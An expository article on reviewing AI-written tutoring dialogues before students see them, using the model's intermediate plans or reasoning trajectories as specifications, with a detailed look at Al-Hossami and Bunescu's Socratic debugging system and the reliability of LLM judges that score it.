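# Using a model's intermediate reasoning to check and control AI-written tutoring dialogues before students see them

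## What can be checked before a tutoring dialogue reaches a student

Current AI tutors are large language models that teach by conversation. The model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. For a tutor, that text is mostly a prompt containing the exercise, the student's attempt, instructions on how to teach, and often the correct answer. Language models are attractive as tutors because nobody has to write each hint, as authors did for older tutoring programs, but this also means that normally nobody reads the tutor's lines before the student does.

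Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested a typical AI tutor. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, coached adults who were learning to turn word problems about fences into equations. It was given the problem, the correct equation and a prewritten explanation, and was told to withhold the answer and guide the learner to it with questions. No human reviewed its messages. Of the 400 participants, 99 had this tutor, and they corrected 131 of their 206 errors while talking with it. On test questions similar to the practised ones, they scored 0.24 standard deviations above people who had read explanations instead (p = 0.048, only just below the usual 0.05 threshold). They had no advantage on less similar questions. An unreviewed tutor can evidently help, but the experiment measured learning, time and motivation, not the accuracy of each message, so some learners may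 have read something false despite the average gain.

That experiment used Socratic tutoring, which is teaching by questions that lead the student to a conclusion without stating it. It is aimed mainly at misconceptions, which are specific false beliefs that explain errors, as opposed to slips. *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2025) gives the example of a beginner who believes that a computer adds before it divides, and so writes x + y / 2 for the average of two numbers. An instructor could simply state the rule, but a Socratic tutor hopes that a student who runs into the contradiction without being told the rule will drop the belief for good.

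Some systems have the model first write a plan, an outline or a chain of inferences, and then write the dialogue from it. Al-Hossami and Bunescu, for example, use a numbered chain that ends by contradicting the student's false belief. An intermediate structure is any explicit, organised text that the model writes before the final output. A reviewer might be able to use it as a specification, meaning a statement of what the output must do, and check the output against it.

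### What goes wrong in the dialogue

Factual errors are the easiest failure to describe. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) documents them in feedback to 70 statistics students, written by a model that had access to the correct answers. In a question about owners of cats and dogs, the model brought in birds and fishes, which probably did little harm. In eight other pieces of feedback, it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories have none. A student still learning the distinction would have trouble noticing that mistake.

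A tutoring model can also know the correct answer and still misjudge a student's work. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on single steps of logic proofs, where a program can list every valid step and so check the models' judgements. All seven almost always recognised the ideal next step. They did much worse on steps that were valid but roundabout, and on steps that were wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model accepted about 70% of the wrong steps as valid; GPT-4.1 and o3 wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected steps at rates between 29% and 41%. These models are now old and the "students" were also language models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current tutors. Showing a model the full expert solution, and not just the correct next step, made almost no difference to its diagnosis.

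Premature disclosure, a failure peculiar to teaching, occurs when a tutor turn gives away an answer or an inference that the student should have reached alone. The disclosure is often part of a question. Al-Hossami and Bunescu quote a generated turn in which the tutor says that the student's assumption "leads to a final result of 2.0" and only then asks how this compares with the program's output, so the student only has to agree. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines leaks more broadly, to include any turn that narrows the search so far that the learner no longer constructs the key step. By that standard, even the fence tutor arguably leaked when it asked a learner whether a gate took up a whole side of the yard or "just a 10-foot section of that side", since only one answer is plausible.

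Finally, the turns can be in a poor order even if each one is true and discreet. For instance, the tutor may drill a new procedure before the student has any reason to doubt the old one. *SafeTutors* (2026) makes the general point that tutoring failures can accumulate, or emerge only over several turns, so tests of single replies miss them.

### Reading the finished dialogue, or the plan first

The direct way to catch all this is to check the finished text against a list of criteria. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) sensibly requires a good reply to be factually correct, identify the student's actual mistake, address the core misconception in manageable steps, and not invent errors. A teacher can apply such a list to a few dialogues, but for thousands, developers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output against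 written criteria. One of the prompts in *GRADE* (2026), for example, has the judge decide whether a tutor correctly located the student's mistake and answer "yes", "no" or "to some extent".

Judges are cheap, and they are fallible in ways that matter here. Yasir and colleagues had each model write feedback in the role of a fellow student, and then prompted the same model to act as judge, with the full solution and that feedback in front of it. Where the first feedback had missed an error, the judge often missed it too. Kadir's results are starker. A panel of three Gemini models read 599 tutor replies and by majority vote flagged 181 as leaks. A strict automatic check before release brought that number to zero, but it did so by replacing 581 of the 599 replies with stock ones, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. Nor did zero flags mean zero leaks. At least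 one of the three judges still objected to 237 of the released replies. In a separate exercise with human raters, the panel's majority caught only about a tenth of the outputs that most of the humans considered leaks. (The humans did not agree especially well with each other either.)

Disclosure is difficult to check partly because it depends on a turn's purpose as well as its words. "The common denominator is six" gives away a step if the student was about to work it out, but is ordinary teaching if the tutor is going through a worked example. Someone who checks only the finished dialogue has to guess what each turn was for. Kadir removes the need to guess by attaching a declared contract to every reply, such as "scaffold a subgoal but withhold the decisive calculation". An intermediate structure can specify more than this contract, since it can cover the whole dialogue and name the particular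 inferences that this student should make.

A reviewer who has the dialogue's structure can check that first, then check each turn against its step. The structure is short and states the diagnosis and the order of steps, so the reviewer can catch an error in the diagnosis before anyone works on the wording. Several systems already check the structure first. In *SocraticRepair* (2026), a tutor for debugging programs, one model verifies the plan before another writes any dialogue, and a plan that fails goes back for up to three new attempts. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), the dialogue-writing prompt instructs the model to review and refine an outline of the turns before writing them.

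Splitting the review into two checks creates two chances for error instead of one, and if the same sort of model does both, it may make the same sort of mistake twice. The structure will not contain a false aside that the model adds to an otherwise faithful turn, so a reviewer still has to look for anything in the dialogue that has no counterpart in the structure. In a live conversation, the student may also not follow the path at all.

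### Three questions about one fractions error

Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The likely misconception is that one adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms. A model produces this plan for a dialogue:

1. The student compares 2/5 with 1/2 and finds that 2/5 is smaller.
2. The student predicts that 1/2 plus something positive must be larger than 1/2.
3. The student concludes that 2/5 cannot be the sum.
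4. The student rewrites the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6.
5. The student adds them and gets 5/6.

A plan is valid if it is correct and fit for teaching. The arithmetic here is correct, since 2/5 is 0.4. The contradiction in step 3 will arise with any positive fractions, because adding tops and bottoms gives a number between the two fractions (or equal to them, if they are equal), whereas their true sum is larger than both. Validity also depends on the student. The diagnosis may be wrong if the same student correctly added 1/2 and 1/4 a minute ago, and the plan fails at its first step if the student cannot yet compare 2/5 with 1/2.

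Conformance means that the dialogue carries out the plan, turn by turn. "Which is bigger, 2/5 or 1/2?" conforms to step 1, but "2/5 is smaller than 1/2, so can your answer be right?" does not, because it states the finding of step 1 and nearly gives away step 3. Here the plan lets a reviewer decide whether the tutor gives too much away by looking at two lines of text.

Validity and conformance come apart in both directions. Had the model written in step 4 that the student should rewrite both fractions as fifths, a dialogue could follow the plan perfectly and teach nonsense. A sound plan, on the other side, does nothing for a dialogue that ignores it. (A dialogue that departs from the plan might still be good; perhaps it uses a chocolate bar instead. Failed conformance is a reason to look closer, and not proof of bad teaching.)

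A written trace is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the output, which here means that the plan produced the dialogue. The other two checks can't establish this, because their results would be the same if a colleague had written the plan the day after the dialogue. The model might have written the same conversation without a plan, since its prompt already contained the exercise and the wrong answer, and comparing a suspicious sum with one half is a common teaching move.

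An intervention test checks whether a model's intermediate text, such as a plan, controls the dialogue it writes. The tester edits the plan, has the model write the dialogue again, and checks whether the dialogue changes as the edit implies. For example, the tester could replace steps 1 and 2 with a chocolate bar of six squares and see whether the new dialogue is about chocolate. If it still opens with 2/5 and 1/2, the plan was not controlling the dialogue. Since a model's output varies from one run to the next, the tester also needs a few reruns with the original plan to see how much the dialogue changes without an edit.

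A reviewer who only has to decide whether a student should see a finished plan and dialogue does not need to settle whether the plan is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. If the plan is valid, and the dialogue follows it and adds nothing false, both are good enough regardless of how they were produced.

That changes when the reviewer wants to correct the dialogue by editing the plan. A teacher who thinks step 2 is too abstract may rewrite it and expect the dialogue to follow. If the plan has little influence on the dialogue, the edit will have little effect. A second conformance check would catch the mismatch before the dialogue reached the student, but the teacher would lose an easy way to make corrections and have to go back to rewriting turns by hand. The stakes are higher in a live tutor, where the teacher approves a plan before the turns exist. That approval covers the conversation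 only to the extent that the plan determines the messages or something checks each one before it is sent.

Faithfulness also matters when someone reads the plan as the model's reasons. A teacher might infer from the plan above that the tutor recognised the tops-and-bottoms misconception and would recognise it in the next student. A good match between this plan and this dialogue does not support that inference, because the model could have produced the dialogue by a different process that might fail on the next student.

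### A plan is not the model's thinking

Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is free-form text they generate before answering. It differs from a plan, though the two are easy to confuse because both are "reasoning" that comes before the dialogue. A plan follows the form set by the request for it, and the system feeds it to the model as input for the next stage. A chain of thought has no agreed form and does not correspond step by step with the dialogue, so there is much less to check a turn against.

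Al-Hossami and Bunescu's tool for instructors shows the requested plan, a chain of inferences, as a result and puts the model's own deliberation in a separate panel that the instructor can expand. With such a model there are at least two things to check, whether the plan reflects the deliberation and whether the dialogue follows the plan, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. For example, experiments that found chains of thought to be incomplete or misleading do not show that a dialogue does not follow the plan in its prompt.

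### How little of the chain researchers have tested

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring with language models and records which parts of the tutoring process each one contains. Sixty-two (70.5%) had an explicit teaching policy, a category that includes strategies, limits on help and written plans. Thirty-four (38.6%) measured some outcome for the learner or the task. Only nine (10.2%) connected all four parts of the process: an estimate of what the learner knows or believes, a tutor action that depends on this estimate, a teaching policy, and an outcome.

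"Outcome" is used broadly here and includes success on a task during the session. Ten of the 88 studies measured learning in real people, and one of those looked at delayed retention or transfer to new material. The sample is a structured selection rather than a census of the field, and some studies, such as those on how to grade tutors, were not designed to measure learning. Still, explicit teaching policies are common, and evidence about their later effects is scarce.

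Adak and colleagues also insist that including a component in a tutor does not show that it works. If a tutor contains an estimate of the student's knowledge, they want evidence that changing the estimate changes what the tutor does. This is the same intervention test, applied to a student profile instead of a plan. Not all of the evidence so far is reassuring. They cite a 2025 benchmark by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou in which models were given information about the student's errors but adapted their instruction to it only to a limited extent.

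## Reasoning trajectories for debugging conversations: how they are built

*Socratic Questioning of Novice Debuggers* (Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT models could play an instructor helping a beginner fix a short program. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 but still fell short of human experts. Al-Hossami and Bunescu's later system has the model write out the whole argument the student should follow before it writes any of the instructor's questions.

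A reasoning trajectory is a numbered sequence of deductions that starts from a failed test of the student's program and ends by contradicting the student's false belief. In the doctoral dissertation *A Computational Framework for Socratic Debugging Conversations*, Al-Hossami (2025) traces the idea to older research on dialogue systems, where planning a message before wording it had worked better than doing both at once. That may well hold for tutoring too, but every conversation in the experiments came from a trajectory, so they don't show how the method compares with having a model write the dialogue directly.

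### Four inputs and two model calls

The first model call receives the problem description, the student's buggy code, a failed test and the misconception. A test calls the student's function with known inputs and compares the returned value with the correct one. For their experiments, Al-Hossami and Bunescu ran every test on each program and had a model pick the simplest failure. They instructed the model to prefer errors that stop the program from running at all, then crashes, then wrong answers with the simplest inputs. The choice affects the trajectory's length because the trajectory starts from this test, and an argument about two small numbers is much shorter than one about a list of fifty.

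The prompt for this call contains five rules, described below, and two worked examples. The model returns a list of steps labelled A.1, A.2 and so on.

The second call takes the finished trajectory, all four original inputs and one worked example, and writes a complete conversation. The teacher opens by asking what the trouble is and then asks one question for each step, and the student answers each with the statement that the step proves. The prompt requires open questions and forbids stating an inference and asking the student to confirm it. For a step proving that Python's `range(1)` must have produced the value 0, Al-Hossami's example of a good question is "Where did the value 0 come from?", and the bad version begins "Isn't it true then that".

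The model writes both the teacher's and the student's lines, and the simulated student always answers correctly. The conversation is a sample that instructors can use to prepare, and a real student may need more or fewer questions. Al-Hossami expects instructors to skip a step when they think the student can make two inferences at once.

The second call still has the code and the misconception in its prompt, so its output needs to be checked against the trajectory. In Al-Hossami and Bunescu's tests, though, an LLM judge passed more than 90% of the teacher turns from every model.

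### The square_average example

Their main example is a function called `square_average`, which should return the square of the average of two numbers. The student computes the average as x + y / 2, believing that Python adds before it divides. For 1 and 3, the function should return 4.0, because the average is 2, but it returns 6.25.

The first half of the trajectory works forwards from what the student believes. With x = 1 and y = 3, the expression is 1 + 3 / 2. A student who believes the addition happens first would calculate 4 / 2 and expect a result of 2 for this test.

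The second half works backwards from what the program did. The function squared the expression's value and returned 6.25, so that value must have been 2.5 or −2.5, not the 2 that the student thinks the program computed.

Al-Hossami writes the result as ±2.5. The returned value alone does not rule out −2.5, and the argument works without ruling it out, although the ± looks fussy because nobody would expect 1 + 3 / 2 to be negative.

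The trajectory ends after giving one case in which the student's belief leads to a false prediction. It never states that Python divides first. Al-Hossami also shows a longer kind of trajectory, which proves the opposite of the misconception in general rather than for one pair of numbers. The system is meant to produce single counterexamples because they usually take fewer steps.

### Five rules for a trajectory

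Every step must follow necessarily from earlier steps, observable facts and correct knowledge of the programming language. The trajectory above argues that adding first would give 2, that the program did not get 2, and that it therefore did not add first. A student who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. It is easy to write a weaker argument that sounds just as good, such as that dividing first would give 2.5, that the program got 2.5, and that Python therefore divides first. This conclusion is true, but the argument only shows that it is the most likely explanation, so a student who is attached to another explanation can keep it.

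The next rule, which is specific to teaching, is that no step may use knowledge that contradicts the student's belief. If the student thinks that `range(n)` starts counting at 1, the trajectory can't assume that it starts at 0. An ordinary fact-check would pass that premise because it is true, but the student would either reject it, which would stall the conversation, or accept it on the teacher's authority, which would make the remaining steps unnecessary. The trajectory must derive the 0 from what the program did. It may still use any other facts about Python or arithmetic, so a step that is unusable with this student may work with another who holds a different misconception.

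Strict deduction conflicts with respect for the student's belief. The quickest way to fill a gap in a proof is to add a fact about Python, and the most useful fact is often the one the student does not believe.

A trajectory must also end at the contradiction, without showing how to fix the program. This leaves the correction to the student, in the hope that it will last. The rule also helps a reviewer. The fix for `square_average` is a pair of brackets, which the trajectory never mentions, so if a teacher turn mentions them, the model must have added that itself.

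The trajectory has to begin with facts from the failed test and trace the program's state from there. The student can run the test and see 6.25 on the screen, so the conversation starts from a fact the student and tutor both accept. Concrete values also make the later steps easy to check, since anyone who doubts that a variable equals 3 on line 5 can print it.

Finally, the model must label the steps in order and cite any earlier step it relies on, except the one immediately before. The labels let the second call pair each question with a step. The citations let a reader check a step by looking up its premises instead of rereading the whole chain, which is useful when the program contains a loop and the trajectory runs to ten steps or more.

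### What the contradiction is supposed to do

This design is based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold conflicting beliefs. Psychologists have found that this discomfort motivates people to resolve the conflict. A student who has said that the expression equals 2, and then agreed that it must have been 2.5 or −2.5, has to give something up, and Al-Hossami and Bunescu hope it will be the belief about the order of operations.

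Dissonance does not determine which belief the student gives up. The student could decide that Python squares numbers in some odd way, or that the test is broken. The trajectory makes these conclusions less likely by seeking agreement on one small statement at a time, but its second half still depends on the student trusting the squaring. An instructor with a doubtful student might do better to drop the square and ask about the plain average, so the student can compare the prediction directly with the returned value.

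No students took part in the experiments, so the lasting change of belief is a prediction. In the original abstract of November 2025, the dissonance "leads the student" to find and update the false belief. In a later, more cautious version, it "is expected to" do so. Al-Hossami lists classroom studies of whether students retain and transfer what they learn as future work.

### Cutting long cases down

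Many real bugs make poor starting points. If a function loops over a long string and uses the misunderstood operation on every pass, the trajectory has to trace every pass, and the student has to keep track of it all. Al-Hossami describes a case like this in which the student also holds two misconceptions about strings. Al-Hossami thinks students find it easier to deal with concrete misconceptions one at a time than to deal with both merged into the general belief that string methods change the string itself.

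The proposed remedy is to simplify the problem, the code and the test until they isolate one misconception, while staying as close to the original as possible. In one of the paper's examples, a function is meant to replace vowels in a string, but its list of vowels contains only "a" and the input is a single letter, so the loop runs once. That is enough to expose the student's mistaken belief that Python's `replace` changes the original string rather than returning a new one.

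Simplifying the student's program is still mostly a plan, as the pipeline has no model call for it. Adding one would require another check, because the smaller program must fail for the same reason as the original. Running it shows whether it fails, but someone has to judge why. The student must also recognise the smaller program as a version of their own, or the contradiction will seem to be about someone else's code.

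### Two slips in a printed example

In at least one version of the paper, the figure that presents `square_average` contains two mistakes. The student's opening line gives the returned and expected values as 2.5 and 2.0, but in the failed test they are 6.25 and 4.0. The last step of the trajectory contradicts the prediction of 2 and cites step 3 for it, but that prediction is in step 2.

The wrong numbers are probably an accident. The paper's appendix uses a simpler function, `calculate_average`, which returns 2.5 instead of 2.0 when called with 1 and 3, and the numbers may have been left in when someone turned one example into the other. They are easy to miss in the conversation because 2.0 is the average of 1 and 3, and the faulty expression does give 2.5. But anyone who compares the line with a one-sentence description of the failed test will see the mismatch.

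This slip would matter in a lesson because half of the trajectory is meant to lead the student from 6.25 back to 2.5, and a student who starts by saying 2.5 has already finished that half.

A reviewer who compared the conversation only with the trajectory might still miss it, because the opening exchange comes before the turns that correspond to steps. The reviewer would have to check that exchange against the failed test, which is one of the system's inputs. A reviewer who uses a trajectory as a specification therefore needs the inputs as well.

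Students would not see the wrong citation, and the argument is sound without it, but the error shows how citations make reasoning easier to check. If the last step had only stated that the result contradicts the student's belief, readers would have filled in the premise themselves and noticed nothing. Because the step cites its premise, a reader can look it up and find that it is the wrong one. A simple program could confirm that step 3 exists, but only a person or model that understands both steps could see that step 3 does not contain the contradicted statement.

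This illustration shows that such mistakes can remain in text that people have prepared for publication, even in an example with two inputs and one line of arithmetic. One illustration can't show how often models make them.

### What the instructor sees

Al-Hossami and Bunescu built a web application around the two calls. The instructor enters the problem, the student's code, and descriptions of the failed test and the misconception, and chooses a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. Within seconds the application shows the trajectory, the sample conversation and the separate panel with the model's own thinking. A label beside each exchange in the conversation gives the step it corresponds to.

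Al-Hossami imagines instructors using it during office hours, when a student arrives with a program that does not work. The instructor talks to the student in person, so they can read every generated line before the student sees or hears it. They will not have long to read while the student waits, but the labels make it quick to compare a doubtful question with its step.

As Al-Hossami describes it, the application does not pause between the two calls to let the instructor correct the trajectory. An instructor who dislikes a step can change the inputs and run everything again, or ask a better question. A pause would be easy to add because the second call takes the trajectory as ordinary text. It would also make it easy to run an intervention test, for instance by changing the numbers in one step.

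The sample conversation in the published screenshots uses `calculate_average` again, with a student who believes that addition comes first. When the teacher asks the student to put 1 and 3 into the expression, the student replies "I get 1 + 3 / 2 = 2.5". This is odd, because someone who held that belief and worked it out by hand would get 2. Perhaps the simulated student is repeating the program's output, which was 2.5. But the prompt tells the model to have the student state what each step proves, which is a different task from answering as a person with the misconception would.

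### The diagnosis comes from outside

The misconception is an input, so neither call has to determine whether the student really holds it. This caused little trouble in the experiments because the researchers mostly started from a misconception and made code to fit it, whereas in a classroom the code comes first and someone has to guess the misconception behind it. Of the 227 cases, 207 were correct programs that a model had rewritten to contain a bug caused by a chosen misconception, and the other 20 were handwritten. A separate check by a model removed programs that did not show the chosen misconception.

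Suppose the student who wrote x + y / 2 knows that Python divides first, but thinks the average of two numbers is the first plus half of the second. The code and the failed test are the same. If the instructor enters the belief that Python adds first, the system can produce the same trajectory as before, with every deduction in order and every question matched to its step. The simulated student will answer as if it held that belief, but the real student will say that 1 + 3 / 2 is 2.5, that its square is 6.25, and that the mistake is therefore in the test.

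An attentive instructor would notice a wrong diagnosis early, because the first half of the trajectory asks the student to state what the belief predicts. If the belief predicts 2 and the student answers 2.5, the student does not hold it. The question therefore tests the diagnosis, as long as the instructor treats an unexpected answer as evidence and doesn't steer the student back to the script. A reviewer who reads only the generated conversation can't test the diagnosis this way, because the simulated student was written to fit it.

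A model could also make the diagnosis. *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2026) presents a separate tool that looks for misconceptions in a student's code. Al-Hossami reports that the best version was right 78.5% of the time when given one program and 82.0% when given several that might share a misconception. Accuracy fell to 42–50% on beliefs that require the model to reason from the student's point of view, such as beliefs about the order of operations. The belief in the `square_average` example is of this kind. The version that scored 82.0% also reported a misconception in about four out of ten sets of programs that contained none.

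These results come from 2025 models. Newer ones would probably do better, but the evidence is also limited. Al-Hossami points out that some errors are typos rather than misconceptions, and that code alone often doesn't show what its author was thinking. A student who left out the brackets by accident writes the same x + y / 2 as one who thinks they are unnecessary. An instructor can ask the student which it was, but even a better model can't tell from that line.

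Some misconceptions never reach this system, because a trajectory must start from a failed test. The faulty `square_average` returns the right answer when the first number is 0, so a student whose tests all began with 0 would pass them and keep the false belief. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, found that models also under-detect misconceptions when flawed reasoning happens to reach a correct answer, using student responses from Eedi, a mathematics platform.

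## Reasoning trajectories for debugging conversations: how well they passed their checks

Al-Hossami and Bunescu tested their method on 227 buggy programs covering 40 misconceptions about Python. They used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each at two or three settings for how much it reasons before answering, for 14 configurations in total. For each program, every configuration wrote a trajectory and then a conversation based on it. The 3,178 trajectories contain 22,506 steps, about seven each, so an LLM judge did almost all of the grading.

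### Making the buggy programs

The programs began as 558 correct solutions to 501 problems. Most of the problems come from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that researchers built to test code-writing models. A simple script matched each misconception to solutions containing the feature it concerns. For a misconception about the order of operations, for instance, the solution had to combine operators such as + and / in one expression.

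Al-Hossami gives an example of a poor match between a misconception and a program. Some students think that `x == a or b` compares x with both a and b. A model had to work this belief into a program about palindromes, where it had no natural place. The model added a condition that no student would have had a reason to write, because under the student's reading it checks whether a number equals its own first digit.

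Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 250 matched solutions as a student with the misconception might have written them. A judge checked each for the misconception and returned comments for up to three rounds of revision. The researchers then discarded 17 programs that still passed every test and 26 that did not show the misconception. They added the 20 handwritten programs to the rest.

Each remaining case has one known misconception that is visible in the code and makes a test fail. Real submissions are messier, and the models would probably do worse on them.

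### What counted as valid

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking, judged each trajectory against 11 criteria. Most of these restate the five rules in the prompt for writing trajectories. The others require distinct steps, specific line numbers and values, and correct statements about Python. A trajectory that fails any of the 11 is invalid.

Al-Hossami and Bunescu call a teacher turn "grounded" if its question leads the student to the inference in its own step and no other, without stating that inference. They count a conversation as valid if all its teacher turns are grounded. A turn may repeat facts from earlier steps. These criteria test whether a turn follows its step and whether it gives away the inference too early, but not whether the step is true.

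### The scores

Seven of the 14 configurations appear here, including the highest and lowest result in each column.

| Configuration | Valid trajectories | Fully valid conversations | Grounded turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 91.1% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 90.7% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 87.2% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 85.3% | 78.7% | 95.5% |
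| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 83.5% | 86.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 62.6% | 68.3% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 59.5% | 92.1% | 98.0% |

Newer models have superseded these late-2025 ones and would probably score higher, so the patterns in the results are more useful than the absolute scores.

In 13 of the 14 configurations, more conversations than trajectories passed their checks. The gap was widest for GPT-5-mini, which wrote weak trajectories but good conversations about them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning did better on trajectories. Using one model for the trajectory and another for the conversation might work best, but we can't tell from these scores. Each configuration worked from its own trajectories, and some may be easier to turn into conversations than others.

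The turn scores look high partly because they count single turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning got 93.2% of its turns right, but its conversations had eight or nine turns each, and almost a third of the conversations contained at least one bad turn. If the bad turns had fallen at random, nearly half the conversations would have had one, so they must cluster in certain conversations. Al-Hossami and Bunescu's abstract gives 98.7% as the share of valid "conversation turns", but the results give it as the share of valid whole conversations for GPT-5 at low effort, where 99.4% of turns were valid.

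Extra reasoning usually improved trajectory scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 62.6% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 80.6% to 87.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and GPT-5-mini did worse at low effort than at minimal effort. With 227 programs, each score has a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so the two GPT-5 rows in the table are effectively tied on trajectories.

Al-Hossami and Bunescu also noticed that shorter trajectories were slightly more likely to be valid, which makes sense because one bad step makes the whole trajectory invalid. But length explains little, since GPT-5-mini at low effort wrote fewer steps than GPT-5 at low effort and still failed about four times as often.

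### Good conversations about bad arguments

Since the judge scores a conversation against its trajectory, a conversation can pass with excellent questions about a faulty argument. The percentages for GPT-5-mini at low effort correspond to 135 valid trajectories and 209 valid conversations out of 227 cases, so at least 74 valid conversations, about a third of all cases, must have come from trajectories that the judge had rejected.

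The 98.7% is therefore not the share of conversations that are ready for a student. Those have to pass both checks, and Al-Hossami and Bunescu do not report how many did. For GPT-5 at low effort, it is easy to estimate:

- Assuming that the two checks are independent, the share that passes both is 0.907 × 0.987 = 0.895, or about 90%.
- Without that assumption, 21 trajectories and 3 conversations failed, so between 203 and 206 of the 227 cases passed both checks, or 89.4% to 90.7%.

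Multiplying the pass rates assumes that the checks are independent, which is doubtful because a muddled trajectory may be harder to turn into questions. The assumption makes little difference here, but it matters more for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, where multiplying gives 67% and the true figure could be between 64% and 79%.

Some of the rejected trajectories would have done no harm in a lesson. The totals do not distinguish missing citations from broken arguments, so the share of usable conversations could be higher than these estimates. It could also be lower if the judge approved trajectories it should have rejected.

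### Is checking easier than writing?

Al-Hossami and Bunescu justify using a judge partly by arguing that "verification is much easier than generation". This is true of many problems. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check.

They also compared the judge's verdicts with those of an experienced programmer who knows theorem proving. Al-Hossami's dissertation identifies this expert as one of the authors. The expert graded 30 trajectories, ten each from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the judge gave the same verdict on 23 (76.7%). In a separate comparison on 88 teacher turns, the judge and a human agreed on 85 (96.6%).

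These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 88% for the trajectories and about 90% to 99% for the turns. The interval for the turns is too narrow, because the 88 turns come from only 15 trajectories and turns in the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

The result for turns is also less impressive than it looks. Across the full experiment, the judge passed about 97% of the turns from these three configurations. If the human passed a similar share, a judge that approved every turn would also have agreed about 97% of the time, and the 88 turns would include only two or three bad ones, too few to show how often the judge misses a disclosure. Al-Hossami describes two of the three disagreements, and in both the judge rejected a turn that the human accepted. One opened with "Let's trace through the code execution", which the judge apparently rejected as irrelevant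 to the step. The other appears under a heading about the judge being too lenient, evidently by mistake. Errors like these would take a reviewer a little time, but they would not let a bad question through.

For trajectories, the errors that Al-Hossami describes are in the opposite direction, with the judge approving arguments that the expert rejected. The judge passed about 88% of all trajectories from these three configurations. If it passed the same share of the 30, the expert accepted only about 65% of them in the worst case, where all seven disagreements were false approvals.

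Trajectories were unsurprisingly harder to check. The judge checks a question against its step by comparing two short pieces of text. To check that a step follows necessarily, it has to look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and finding one takes some creativity. So the sudoku comparison works for conformance but much less well for validity.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

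*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge's pass rate is generally a biased estimate of the true rate. Correcting it requires both the share of good outputs the judge passes and the share of bad outputs it rejects, and a single agreement figure doesn't separate them.

The correction can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge passes every valid trajectory but rejects only half of the invalid ones. If v is the true share of valid trajectories, the judge will pass a share of v + (1 − v)/2. That share is 0.911 for GPT-5 at medium effort, the best score in the study, so the true share would be 0.822.

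Comparisons between models need even more care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming, without a justification, that a judge makes the same errors on every model. The expert read trajectories from three of the stronger configurations but none from GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Any plausible correction for judge errors would probably not erase GPT-5's lead of about 30 points over GPT-5-mini at low effort, but it might erase the two-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

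Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also grading its own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that every judge favoured its own outputs to some degree. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so here, the bias did not put it ahead of GPT-5, though it could easily account for two points. The same model had written most of the buggy programs and the descriptions of the failed tests, so if it was wrong about some piece of Python, the error could have passed through several stages without another model checking it.

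### What the judge let through

The most damaging error Al-Hossami found is in a trajectory about a function called `top_k`, which should return the k largest numbers in a list. The student writes `lst.pop(max(lst))`, believing that Python's `pop` removes a given value, but it removes the item at a given position. When the list is 1 to 5, the program tries to remove the item at position 5 and crashes with an IndexError, because Python counts from 0 and the last position is 4.

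Step 5 of the trajectory states that `list.pop(i)` removes the item at index i, and concludes that Python used the 5 as an index. The judge approved this step. Everything in it is true, but it tells the student the answer and breaks the rule against using knowledge that the student's belief contradicts.

A conformance check would not help. The tutor could ask an open question about what `pop` does with its argument, which would match the step without disclosing anything. A student with the misconception would answer incorrectly, because the step requires the knowledge they lack. But the simulated student answers correctly, so the written conversation looks fine.

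Al-Hossami's repair is to take the student's belief seriously for a moment. If `pop` removed values, `pop(5)` would have worked, because 5 is in the list. It raised an error, so `pop` does not do that. This never says what `pop` really does, and it is no longer than the original. (Python's own error message here is "pop index out of range", which may be enough for a student who reads it closely.)

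Another trajectory for the same program made a subtler mistake. It reasoned that since 5 is an invalid index and the call failed, `pop` "must be interpreting" the 5 as an index. This is abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation, which the rules forbid. Python could in principle use the number in some third way and still raise the error.

The same kind of leap appears in a longer example, `count_words`. The student believes that the first character of a string is at position 1, so the loop starts there and skips the character at position 0. Given "I love Python", the function returns 2 instead of 3. One step of the trajectory goes from the fact that a space at position 1 would explain the result to the conclusion that position 1 must hold a space. The conclusion is correct, but the step leaves out what would have happened if position 1 held the "I", as the student thinks.

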